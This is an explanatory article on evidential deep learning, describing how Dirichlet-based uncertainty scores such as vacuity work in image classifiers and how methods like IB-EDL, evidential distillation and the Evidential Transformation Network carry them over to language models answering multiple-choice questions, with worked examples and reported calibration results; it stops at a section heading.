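# Evidential uncertainty methods from image classification, applied to language models answering multiple-choice questions

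## What does an evidential method measure in an image classifier?

Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains a neural network to classify inputs and to estimate how much support each classification has. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced it for image classifiers in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class, whereas an evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a distribution over such probabilities. One run of the network gives both the predicted class and a measure of uncertainty. Older techniques take more computing because they train several networks or sample many predictions from one, as Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) explain in their survey, *Prior and Posterior Networks*.

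*Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to large language models that answer multiple-choice questions, with answer letters in place of image classes. The definitions and usual interpretation of the resulting scores come from the work on images.

### Why one set of probabilities is not enough

An image classifier with K classes ends in K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

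p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level. Suppose the classes are cat, dog, ship and truck. Softmax turns logits of (5, 5, 0, 0) into probabilities of about 0.497 each for cat and dog and 0.003 each for ship and truck. It turns both (5, 5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0, 0) into 0.25 for every class, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum.

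A classifier can split its probability evenly between two classes for two different reasons. Ulmer and colleagues describe a network that gives a new point a probability of one half for each of two overlapping classes. The point may lie in the overlap, where the training data contain plenty of both classes and an even split is correct. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity or noise in the input and more training data would not remove it. Alternatively, the network may have had too little data to tell which class the point belongs to. That uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from the model's lack of knowledge and more data would reduce it. The probabilities alone do not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

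Softmax does not reliably spread probability evenly across the classes when an input is unlike the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step. Their standard network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability in both ranges.

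### From evidence to vacuity

EDL starts by replacing the softmax in the last layer with a function that has no negative outputs. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which leaves positive logits unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Later work, including that of Li and colleagues, often uses softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth curve that approaches zero as z decreases but never reaches it. The output for class i is its evidence, e_i.

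Each evidence value then gets a prior term of one:

α_i = e_i + 1

These α_i are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to every possible set of K probabilities, in proportion to the product of the terms p_i^(α_i − 1). When every α_i equals 1 the density is flat, and all sets of probabilities are equally plausible. Raising one parameter pulls the density towards certainty in that class. Raising all of them together packs it tightly around the middle. The sum of the parameters is the concentration, S, and it equals K plus the total evidence. The mean of the distribution supplies the expected probability of each class:

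p̂_i = α_i / S

The largest of these is the maximum probability, which serves as a simple confidence score.

Evidential methods use a Dirichlet distribution because its parameters can be read as counts of observations. In Bayesian statistics, updating a Dirichlet distribution on labelled examples means adding the number of examples in each class to that class's parameter. Evidence of 16 for cat therefore has the same effect as adding 16 observations of cats to a flat starting distribution. However, the network computes its evidence with a learned function instead of counting examples. One reason to doubt the analogy, given in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), is that a training setting fixes the total evidence when the fit is perfect.

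Sensoy and colleagues took their reading of S from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete knowledge. Subjective logic builds on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, in which belief can go to a single possibility or to a whole set of them. Belief in the whole set commits to nothing: any of the classes may be the true one. An opinion in subjective logic has three parts, a belief mass b_i for each class, an uncertainty mass u, and a base rate for each class, meaning its probability before any evidence comes in. For EDL the first two are

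b_i = e_i / S and u = K / S

The belief masses b_i and the vacuity u add up to one. Vacuity is the share of belief left uncommitted for lack of evidence. Subjective logic converts these quantities to ordinary probabilities by dividing u among the classes in proportion to their base rates. With equal base rates of 1/K, the probability of class i is p̂_i = b_i + u/K, which equals α_i / S.

Since no belief mass can exceed 1 − u, no expected probability can exceed 1 − u(K − 1)/K. With four classes and a vacuity of 0.8, for example, no class can have an expected probability above 0.4. An evidential classifier cannot give a confident prediction with high vacuity, so maximum probability and vacuity are never fully independent.

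### A four-class example

The table works through five possible outputs for the cat, dog, ship and truck classifier.

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | S | Expected probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 0, 0, 0) | (17, 1, 1, 1) | 20 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 |
| (8, 8, 0, 0) | (9, 9, 1, 1) | 20 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 |
| (8, 8, 8, 8) | (9, 9, 9, 9) | 36 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.11 |
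| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 |

Evidence of (16, 0, 0, 0) and evidence of (8, 8, 0, 0) both give a vacuity of 0.20, because vacuity depends only on the total. The maximum probability is 0.85 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. A user who looked only at vacuity would treat a clear cat and an even split between cat and dog as equally well supported, which they are in terms of total evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term dissonance for uncertainty from conflicting evidence, to distinguish it from vacuity.

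EDL adds to softmax a measure of how much evidence supports the class probabilities. The outputs with evidence of (8, 8, 8, 8) and of zero both give each class an expected probability of 0.25, but their vacuities are 0.11 and 1. Evidence of (1, 0, 0, 0) and of (8, 8, 0, 0) also gives similar maximum probabilities, 0.40 and 0.45, but the first output has very little evidence for one class, while the second has strong evidence for two conflicting classes.

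The evidence required for a given vacuity grows with the number of classes. Sensoy and colleagues work through an example with ten classes, a belief of 0.8 in one of them and a vacuity of 0.2, which requires an S of 50 and total evidence of 40. With four classes, the same vacuity requires total evidence of only 16.

### How training sets the evidence

Nobody labels images with the right amount of evidence. The training data contain only the correct class, and the loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has to do the rest. Sensoy and colleagues tried three losses and kept the one based on squared error, because the other two drove belief masses too high and trained less stably. For a single image it is the expected squared distance between the label and a set of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, which works out as

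L = Σ_i [ (y_i − p̂_i)² + p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) / (S + 1) ]

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first part is the prediction error. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, and it shrinks as S grows. Both parts reward evidence for the correct class. If the image shows a cat, evidence of (16, 0, 0, 0) costs about 0.04, evidence of (8, 8, 0, 0) about 0.54, and no evidence at all 0.90. Putting all 16 units on dog costs 1.64.

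This loss alone can be low even when the network gives a good deal of evidence for wrong classes, provided the correct class has more. Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty, which resets the Dirichlet parameter for the correct class to 1 and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting distribution and a flat Dirichlet distribution. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weight on the penalty rises from zero to one over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network does not learn to give no evidence for images it could still learn to classify.

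For the cat image, evidence of (16, 0, 0, 0) incurs no penalty. The eight units on dog in (8, 8, 0, 0) add a penalty of about 2.69, which brings the total loss to 3.23 when the penalty has full weight. An output with no evidence has a loss of only 0.90. So for an image that could equally well be a cat or a dog, the loss is lower when the network outputs no evidence than when it outputs a well-supported tie. This was partly deliberate, because Sensoy and colleagues wanted total evidence to shrink to zero when the network could not classify an image correctly. But it makes the division in the table less clear, because training pushes some ambiguous images towards high vacuity, where they look the same as unfamiliar ones.

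The penalty also doesn't limit evidence for the correct class, as Li and colleagues point out. Raising the cat evidence from 16 to 160 lowers the loss from 0.04 to less than 0.001 and the vacuity from 0.20 to 0.02. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) proved in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that a training image with zero evidence for every class sends no learning signal back through the network, so the images that most need correction have the least effect. They report that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original recipe with ReLU and squared error reaches about 36% accuracy, far below that of an ordinary softmax network.

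### The measures of success

Most tests of an uncertainty score involve out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those the network trained on. The experimenter computes the score for test images from the training dataset and for images from another dataset, then checks how well the score separates the two groups. If vacuity works as intended, it should be higher for images from the other dataset.

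The most common summary of the result is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of unfamiliar images flagged against the share of familiar images flagged by mistake. The area is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores above a random familiar one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel also explain. For example, three familiar images might have vacuities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and three unfamiliar ones 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80. The unfamiliar image has the higher vacuity in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

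AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that is flagged. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) states that a random detector has an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the data, so an AUPR means little unless the reader knows that share and which group counts as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used its maximum probability to tell those photographs from pictures of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUPR was 0.89 with the CIFAR-10 photographs as positives, against a chance level of 0.33, and 0.97 with the scenes as positives, against a chance level of 0.67. These scores are high for a network that was not trained to estimate evidence, and any evidential method has to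 beat them.

Two further measures concern the probabilities themselves. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose 60 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and 40 have a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful, since one that always gives 0.25 to each of four equally common classes has an ECE of zero.

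Negative log-likelihood is a stricter measure. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, summed or averaged over the test set. A probability of 0.85 for the correct class adds 0.16 to the sum, 0.45 adds 0.80, and 0.05 adds 3.00, so confident mistakes increase it sharply.

For an evidential classifier, both measures use the expected probabilities but not vacuity. Evidence of (8, 8, 8, 8) and evidence of (0, 0, 0, 0) give the same expected probabilities, so they get the same scores. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that vacuity tracks ignorance.

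### What the image experiments found

Sensoy and colleagues trained a small evidential network on handwritten digits from MNIST and then tested it on letters. In a second experiment, they trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested on the other five, so none of the available answers could be right. In both experiments, the evidential network was more uncertain about the unfamiliar images than the competing methods were, and it lost little or no accuracy on the familiar ones. Its accuracy on the five familiar CIFAR-10 classes was 83%, compared with 76% for an ordinary softmax network and 84% for the best competing methods.

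In those comparisons, Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the expected probabilities, which is highest when the probabilities are all equal. The rival methods have no vacuity, so they chose a measure that could be computed for every method. To test vacuity directly, they discarded predictions above a vacuity threshold and found that accuracy on the rest rose as they lowered the threshold. This is good evidence that low vacuity goes with correct answers, but weaker evidence that vacuity separates ignorance from ambiguity, because discarding images that are hard for either reason would produce the same rise in accuracy.

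Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, observed that softmax probabilities are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution with α_i = exp(z_i). Multiplying every α_i by the same number does not change this mean, so ordinary training does not determine the concentration. Their Prior Networks learn it from explicit targets. The target is a high concentration, chosen by the designer, for training images and a flat Dirichlet distribution for a separate set of out-of-distribution inputs.

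Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, objected that nobody can collect examples of everything unfamiliar. Their network maps an image to a point in a low-dimensional space and estimates how densely the training images of each class are packed around that point. The evidence for a class is this density times the number of training images in the class. Because each density must integrate to one, the evidence over the whole space adds up to the size of the training set, and a region without training images gets almost none. The method of Sensoy and colleagues neither fixes the total evidence nor forces it to be low away from the training images, so the loss and the penalty determine its concentration.

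An experiment by Malinin and Gales gives the clearest evidence that concentration carries extra information. They added heavy noise to MNIST digits during both training and testing, which made even the familiar images ambiguous, then tried to distinguish digits from characters of other alphabets. The noise lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.584 when they used the entropy of an ordinary network's probabilities, but only from 1.000 to 0.998 when they used a measure of how flat the Prior Network's Dirichlet distribution was.

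That network was trained with out-of-distribution examples. Charpentier and colleagues trained Prior Networks with only random noise as the out-of-distribution data, then tested how well they separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers. With concentration as the score, the better of two versions reached an AUPR of 0.49. The Posterior Network, with the same underlying architecture, reached 0.78. A Dirichlet output can represent ignorance, but whether the network does so depends on how its training sets the concentration.

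### What an image benchmark takes for granted

All of these experiments depend on conditions that image datasets naturally meet, or seem to meet, so there was little need for the papers to discuss them.

- **The classes keep their meaning.** The output for cat stands for cats in every image, in training and in testing.
- **The classes keep their number.** K is the same for every image a given network scores, so differences in K/S between images can come only from the evidence.
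- **One of the classes is right.** Every familiar test image belongs to a class on the list, and experimenters who remove the right class do so on purpose and count the image as unfamiliar.
- **Total evidence tracks what the network learned.** S should be high for images that resemble the training data and low for those that do not.
- **Unfamiliar inputs get their scores over the same classes.** A CIFAR-10 classifier that receives a CIFAR-100 image still distributes its evidence over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, as McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, notes.

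## How is the method fitted to a language model that answers with a letter?

A causal language model predicts the next token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) in a text. Its last layer gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary. Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it works like a classifier with that many classes. It becomes a four-class classifier when the prompt contains four lettered options and the code keeps only the logits for A, B, C and D.

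In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues fine-tuned the older Llama2-7B in this way, with softmax probabilities over the letters. Li and colleagues kept this setup but replaced the softmax with evidence and a Dirichlet distribution.

### From a question to a Dirichlet distribution

McNamara's prompt starts with an instruction to return the label of the correct answer, followed by the question and the options marked A) to D), and ends with "Answer:". The model processes the prompt in one pass and produces a full set of logits at every position. The logits at the last position are for the token after "Answer:", which should be the letter. The code looks up the four letters in the vocabulary and keeps only their logits.

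Suppose the question is which material conducts electricity best, copper is option B, and the logits for A to D are 0.5, 3, −1 and −2. Softplus turns them into evidence of 0.97, 3.05, 0.31 and 0.13. Adding one to each gives the Dirichlet parameters, whose sum S is 8.46. The expected probability of B is 4.05/8.46, or 0.48, and the vacuity is 4/8.46, or 0.47. Softmax would give B a probability of 0.90 from the same logits.

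A pretrained model's logits were trained for softmax, so they make poor evidence until further training adjusts them. *Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) measured this in a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with 94% accuracy. Before any fine-tuning, its calibration error was 4.6% with softmax and 27% with a Dirichlet output. Nearly all of the 27% was underconfidence, because a model that is wrong on only 6% of reviews cannot be overconfident by that much.

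The main reason to discard the rest of the vocabulary is that every class adds one to S before there is any evidence. With 128,000 classes, S would start at 128,000. Evidence of 100 for B would then leave the vacuity at 0.999 and B's expected probability below 0.001. With four classes, the same evidence gives a vacuity of 0.04 and an expected probability of 0.97.

Discarding the other tokens also loses information. If the model's most likely next token is "None" or "The", the method still computes its scores from the logits of the four letters. Because the method takes the answer from the first token after the prompt, the model cannot work through the problem in writing first.

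Several mistakes in the code can spoil the four logits without producing an error message:

- **Padding.** Code that processes prompts in batches fills the shorter ones with padding tokens to make all of them the same length. If the padding comes after the prompt and the code always reads the last position, it gets the logits that follow a padding token instead of those that follow "Answer:". McNamara put the padding on the left, so that every prompt ended at the last position.
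- **Labels that are not letters.** Some questions in ARC, a collection of school science questions, number their options from 1 to 4. McNamara's own code looked for letters and therefore left out 22 of the 1,172 test questions in the harder half of ARC and 98 of the 2,376 in the easier half.
- **The wrong version of a letter.** Many vocabularies have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, mention tokenisation among the things that can affect multiple-choice results, along with the order of the options.

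The evidential losses produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format float16, so McNamara's training collapsed until she switched to 32 bits.

### Training a small part of the model

Fine-tuning every parameter of a model this large takes a great deal of memory, because the training algorithm stores two running averages for each parameter that it changes. Most of the work on evidential language models uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each of the model's large weight matrices W and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, so that an input a produces

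h = Wa + BAa

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A is 8 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 8, so together they contain 65,536 numbers. In Llama2-7B, Yang and colleagues trained about 6 million parameters out of roughly 7 billion.

Li and colleagues also used rank 8. They added the small matrices to the query and value projections, which are parts of the model's attention layers, and to the output layer that computes the logits. On most datasets they trained for 10,080 steps. McNamara repeated the procedure with four questions per step, which took 1 hour and 40 minutes for Llama3-8B on a desktop computer. (It is also possible to add an evidential output to a finished model, as Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, do.)

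At four questions per step, 10,080 steps cover about 40,000 questions. Training therefore goes through a dataset of fewer than 10,000 questions, the size Yang and colleagues concentrated on, at least four times. They note that large pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, but that fine-tuning on small datasets often makes them overconfident. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B answered 68% of the harder ARC questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, with a calibration error of 30%, so its average confidence must have been about 98%.

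### How IB-EDL restrains the evidence

Plain EDL does not fully remove this overconfidence, because its loss always rewards more evidence for the correct answer. A model that learns to produce very large evidence in training may also do so on test questions it gets wrong.

Li and colleagues designed information-bottleneck EDL (IB-EDL) to prevent this. They use the term pre-evidence for the logits that go into softplus. Where plain EDL computes one pre-evidence value for each letter, IB-EDL computes a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ_j and a spread σ_j. A second copy of the output layer supplies the spreads. Training then minimises

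average squared-error loss + β × ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 2 log σ_j)

The first term is the evidential loss from the image work, averaged over random draws from the Gaussian distributions. The second term, weighted by β, is the KL divergence between those distributions and a standard normal distribution, up to a constant. IB-EDL drops the older penalty on evidence for wrong answers.

The second term comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding what an intermediate quantity Z in a network should retain. Z should say as much as possible about the correct answer Y and as little as possible about everything else in the input X. Formally, training maximises

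I(Z, Y) − β I(Z, X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Neither term is practical to compute directly, so Li and colleagues use bounds. The average KL divergence from the standard normal distribution is an upper bound on I(Z, X). If every question produced that same distribution, the pre-evidence would reveal nothing about the question.

The method uses the pre-evidence as Z because fixed formulas convert it into the probability of each answer. If Z were taken from an inner layer, the later layers would only approximate those probabilities, and the bound on I(Z, Y) could fail. The bound applies to a log-likelihood loss, but the experiments use squared error, so the information-theoretic argument motivates the method but does not strictly describe what the experiments optimise.

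Suppose the correct letter has a mean pre-evidence of 16, which softplus turns into evidence of almost exactly 16, and the other letters have no evidence. Raising the mean pre-evidence to 160 lowers the squared-error loss by 0.04. But with the penalty weight β of 0.00001 used for Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it also raises the correct letter's share of the penalty from 0.001 to 0.128, so the total loss goes up. Leaving aside the random draws and the other letters' share of the penalty, the total loss is lowest at a mean pre-evidence of about 40, which gives the correct letter an expected probability of 0.93 and a vacuity of 0.09 for the answer as a whole.

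Li and colleagues justify the standard normal distribution partly by saying that a language model's outputs typically lie between −2 and 2. Ordinary fine-tuning can push them much further apart. After Akturk and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the median gap between the correct letter's logit and the highest logit among the wrong letters was 22.

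The penalty also pulls the pre-evidence towards zero, but softplus turns a pre-evidence of 0 into an evidence of 0.69. If all four letters have a pre-evidence of 0, S is 6.77 and the vacuity is 0.59. A question about which the pre-evidence retains no information would therefore get this vacuity, although the usual reading of the score suggests a value near 1.

During training, IB-EDL draws 20 values of the pre-evidence for each question, computes the loss for each draw and averages the losses. Each draw is the mean plus the spread times a random number, so gradients can reach both the mean and the spread. At test time it again draws 20 values, but averages them before applying softplus. The average of 20 draws is close to the mean, so the spread has little direct influence on the final vacuity. Li and colleagues describe an optional correction that subtracts a multiple of the spread from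 each Dirichlet parameter, but left it out of their main experiments.

All 20 draws come from a single pass through the model, so they take very little computation. The second output layer adds about 2% to both the parameters and the computation of Llama2-7B. On one graphics processor, Llama3-8B answered 68 questions per second with IB-EDL and 70 with ordinary fine-tuning. An ensemble of three models answered 26, and Laplace-LoRA, the Bayesian method of Yang and colleagues, answered 6.

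### Calibration on familiar questions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B separately on each of six datasets and tested each model on new questions from the same dataset. They used OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, the two halves of ARC, SciQ (science exam questions) and RACE (reading comprehension). They compared IB-EDL with ordinary fine-tuning, three non-evidential methods and four evidential ones. One of the evidential methods, R-EDL, replaces the 1 in α_i = e_i + 1 with an adjustable number.

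On OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B had a calibration error of 10.52% after ordinary fine-tuning, 8.28% with plain EDL, 4.68% with R-EDL and 2.34% with IB-EDL. Accuracy was similar for all four methods, between 87.7% and 89.0%. The table lists Llama3-8B's calibration errors on all six datasets, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Laplace-LoRA | Plain EDL | R-EDL | IB-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
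| ARC, harder half | 19.68 | 18.49 | 6.52 | 10.09 | 2.78 |
| ARC, easier half | 7.18 | 3.33 | 5.94 | 2.93 | 2.70 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.52 | 5.26 | 8.28 | 4.68 | 2.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.29 | 6.62 | 7.43 | 6.59 | 4.34 |
| SciQ | 5.74 | 2.47 | 11.13 | 3.18 | 3.86 |
| RACE | 7.95 | 3.61 | 6.51 | 2.61 | 4.47 |

IB-EDL had the lowest error on four of the six datasets, but Laplace-LoRA and R-EDL both did better on SciQ and RACE. With Llama2-7B, IB-EDL had the lowest error on all six. With Mistral-7B, it had the lowest on three, and its 4.99% error on SciQ was no better than the 4.98% of ordinary fine-tuning. In total, IB-EDL had the lowest error in 13 of 18 comparisons, sometimes by less than the variation between the three training runs.

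Plain EDL was worse calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ, where Llama3-8B answered 93% of the questions correctly. Overconfidence could account for at most 7 points of EDL's 11-point calibration error, so the model must have been underconfident on many questions. Evidential training can therefore replace overconfidence with underconfidence, especially on easy datasets.

The tuning also favoured IB-EDL in the comparison. Li and colleagues searched for the best β for each model and dataset, choosing values from 0.0000005 to 0.001, but ran R-EDL and Laplace-LoRA with the settings from the original papers. The choice of β was not critical in the one case they examined in detail, Llama2-7B on the harder half of ARC, where every value they tried cut the calibration error by at least 40% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

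Two later studies found smaller benefits. McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA twice, once with the code that Li and colleagues released and once with her own. IB-EDL's calibration error was 3.1% and 2.8%, close to the published figure. Plain EDL's was 4.3% and 4.1%, about half the published 8.28%. IB-EDL's advantage shrank from 6 percentage points to just over 1, and plain EDL had a slightly better negative log-likelihood both times. Each figure comes from a single training run.

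Akturk and colleagues, who include two of the creators of IB-EDL, tested it on Qwen2-7B with the same six datasets, running each method five times. They also tested temperature scaling, which the original comparison did not include. Temperature scaling divides all the logits of an ordinary fine-tuned model by one number, chosen to fit a separate set of labelled questions. This softens the probabilities without changing which answer is most probable.

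Temperature scaling had a lower calibration error than IB-EDL on five of the six datasets. The exception was SciQ, where the error was 2.89% with IB-EDL and 3.07% with temperature scaling. On OpenBookQA, where IB-EDL had done so well with Llama3-8B, its error was 9.37%, barely lower than the 9.55% from ordinary fine-tuning, while temperature scaling had an error of 4.13%.

The experiments show that IB-EDL usually gives more accurate confidence than ordinary fine-tuning on questions like those in the training data. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, often improves calibration more, so better calibration alone is a weak reason to use IB-EDL. Temperature scaling produces no vacuity, so the stronger case for an evidential method depends on whether vacuity is useful, which calibration tests cannot show. Li and colleagues tested vacuity on questions from other datasets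 and reported AUROCs of up to 0.95, but differences in the number of options distort those results.

All these models have seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and choose from a short list of options. Uncertainty in longer, open-ended answers is still hard to measure, according to MCML (2025), the Munich research centre where IB-EDL originated.

### Training with wrong labels

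Li and colleagues also randomly changed the labels of 30% of the training questions and tested the resulting models on questions with correct labels. IB-EDL was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The accuracy of Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA fell from 88.6% to 78.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 89.0% to 86.1% with IB-EDL. The other evidential methods also performed well. On the harder half of ARC, Llama3-8B reached 71.3% with R-EDL, 68.5% with IB-EDL and 57.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

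However, IB-EDL had a higher calibration error than ordinary fine-tuning on five of the six datasets for each of the three models. With Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, the error was 17.4% for IB-EDL and 3.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compared calibration only among the evidential methods in this test, arguing that the other methods were much less accurate.

The design of the test probably explains part of the problem. On SciQ, Llama3-8B with IB-EDL was 93% accurate with a calibration error of 25%, so its average confidence was only about 70%. That would be reasonable for predicting the training labels, many of which were wrong, but it is too low for a test set with correct labels. The experiment is good evidence that IB-EDL resists memorising wrong answers. It also shows that an evidential model's confidence reflects the quality of its training labels, even when its answers are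 mostly right.

### Learning from a teacher's disagreements

Labels that give only the correct answer don't determine the right amount of evidence. Nemani and colleagues supply that information through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs.

The teacher is a version of Mistral-7B that receives each text several times, with instructions that have the same meaning but different wording. Each wording yields a set of class probabilities. A small set of labelled examples determines how much weight each wording gets. The method treats variation in the probabilities across wordings as epistemic uncertainty.

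The student has the same architecture as the teacher but a Dirichlet output, and is trained with LoRA. Its loss is low when its Dirichlet distribution gives a high density to the teacher's sets of probabilities. If the teacher's probability that a review is positive is about 0.9 for every wording, a high concentration fits best. If that probability ranges from 0.5 to 1 across wordings, a lower concentration fits better. The loss doesn't use the correct labels, which are used only to decide when to stop training. For comparison, Nemani and colleagues trained a second student with a softmax output on the average of the teacher's probabilities.

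The tasks were classifying sentiment in Amazon reviews and the SST-2 dataset, sorting YouTube comments into two classes, and sorting Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics. As in image classification, each class means the same thing for every input. The experiments show that a language model can learn a Dirichlet output, but they do not test answer letters whose meaning depends on the question.

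| Dataset | Accuracy: teacher | Accuracy: Dirichlet student | Calibration error: teacher | Calibration error: Dirichlet student | Calibration error: softmax student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.9% | 95.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| SST-2 | 95.5% | 95.4% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Yahoo Answers | 59.3% | 61.0% | 19.4% | 4.2% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | 87.5% | 90.0% | 3.1% | 9.7% | 1.5% |

The Dirichlet student was at least as accurate as the teacher, to within 0.1 percentage points, and better calibrated on every dataset except YouTube. It needed one pass per text, which made it 11 to 36 times faster. The softmax student was nearly as accurate and just as fast, so the speed comes from distillation, not the Dirichlet output.

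Nemani and colleagues also trained the student on Amazon reviews and tested it on YouTube comments. The entropy of its expected probabilities separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.96. However, only 0.03 of the student's average entropy of 0.59 on the comments was epistemic. The teacher's epistemic component was 0.08. The student became more uncertain about unfamiliar text, but its Dirichlet distribution represented nearly all of that uncertainty as ambiguity in the comments.

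A further experiment on the YouTube data compared the student's learned concentration, S, with a fixed one. The learned S ranged only from 2 to 12 across the test comments. Models that used the same well-chosen S for every comment did slightly better. The best fixed value was about 10 for accuracy and negative log-likelihood, and about 100 for calibration error. However, a fixed S cannot be used to tell familiar comments from unfamiliar ones.

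## Does the same method behave alike on images and on answer letters?

Published results on images and on language models are hard to compare because the training methods and measures usually differ too. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun and colleagues added the same kind of evidential output to image classifiers and language models, then tested both with the same measures.

### One scaling factor for all the logits

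The Evidential Transformation Network (ETN) is a small network attached to a finished classifier, whose own parameters stay frozen. Its input is the classifier's last hidden state, the vector from which the final layer computes the logits. Its output determines a factor a that multiplies all the logits. The Dirichlet parameters are then

α_i = softplus(a z_i) + b

The prior term b replaces the usual 1. Training sets its value, which is the same for every class.

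ETN predicts a Gamma distribution over positive values of a and draws 20 values from it. It computes the expected probabilities for each draw and averages them. Multiplying by a positive factor and adding the same b to every class cannot change which class ranks highest, so ETN always gives the same answer as the frozen model.

For the earlier question about copper, a factor of 1 and a prior term of 1 again give an expected probability of 0.48 for B and a vacuity of 0.47. A factor of 10 changes these to 0.79 and 0.10, and a factor of 0.1 changes them to 0.27 and 0.59. A larger factor therefore raises both the model's confidence and its concentration.

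The target for every training example is a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 10,000 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. Training minimises an upper bound on the KL divergence between this target and the predicted distribution. The bound includes a term that penalises Gamma distributions that differ from a preset one. The preset distribution peaks at 10 for CIFAR-10, 5 for ImageNet and 100 for the language models. Chun and colleagues use a separate factor for each input because ordinary training leaves the concentration undetermined.

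The target is equally concentrated for hard and easy examples, so differences in evidence must come from the frozen model's mistakes. If the model favours a wrong letter and gives the other three almost no evidence, then with a prior term of 1, each further unit of evidence for the wrong letter adds between 8 and 10 to the loss. If the model favours the correct letter, more evidence lowers the loss. Training therefore rewards large factors where the frozen model is probably right and small ones where it is probably wrong. The resulting evidence is closer to a forecast of correctness than to a count of similar training examples.

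### Detecting wrong answers

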